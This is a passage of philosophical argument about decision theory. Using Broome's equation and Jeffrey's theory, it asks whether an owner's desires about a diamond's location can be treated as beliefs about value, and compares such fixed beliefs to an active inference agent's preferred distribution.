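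Broome's equation gives the clearest description, on which the owner's beliefs about where the diamond is have changed but her beliefs about how good each situation would be have not. This restores the separation as one between beliefs about facts and beliefs about value. It holds only if a proposition about value keeps its meaning when the facts change, but *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* shows that the equation is consistent with Jeffrey's theory on the assumption that the contents of such propositions aren't fixed. Anyone who treats desires as beliefs would also have to explain what evidence could change the owner's beliefs about value. If no evidence could, they would be as fixed as an active inference agent's preferred distribution, and there would be little reason to call them beliefs.
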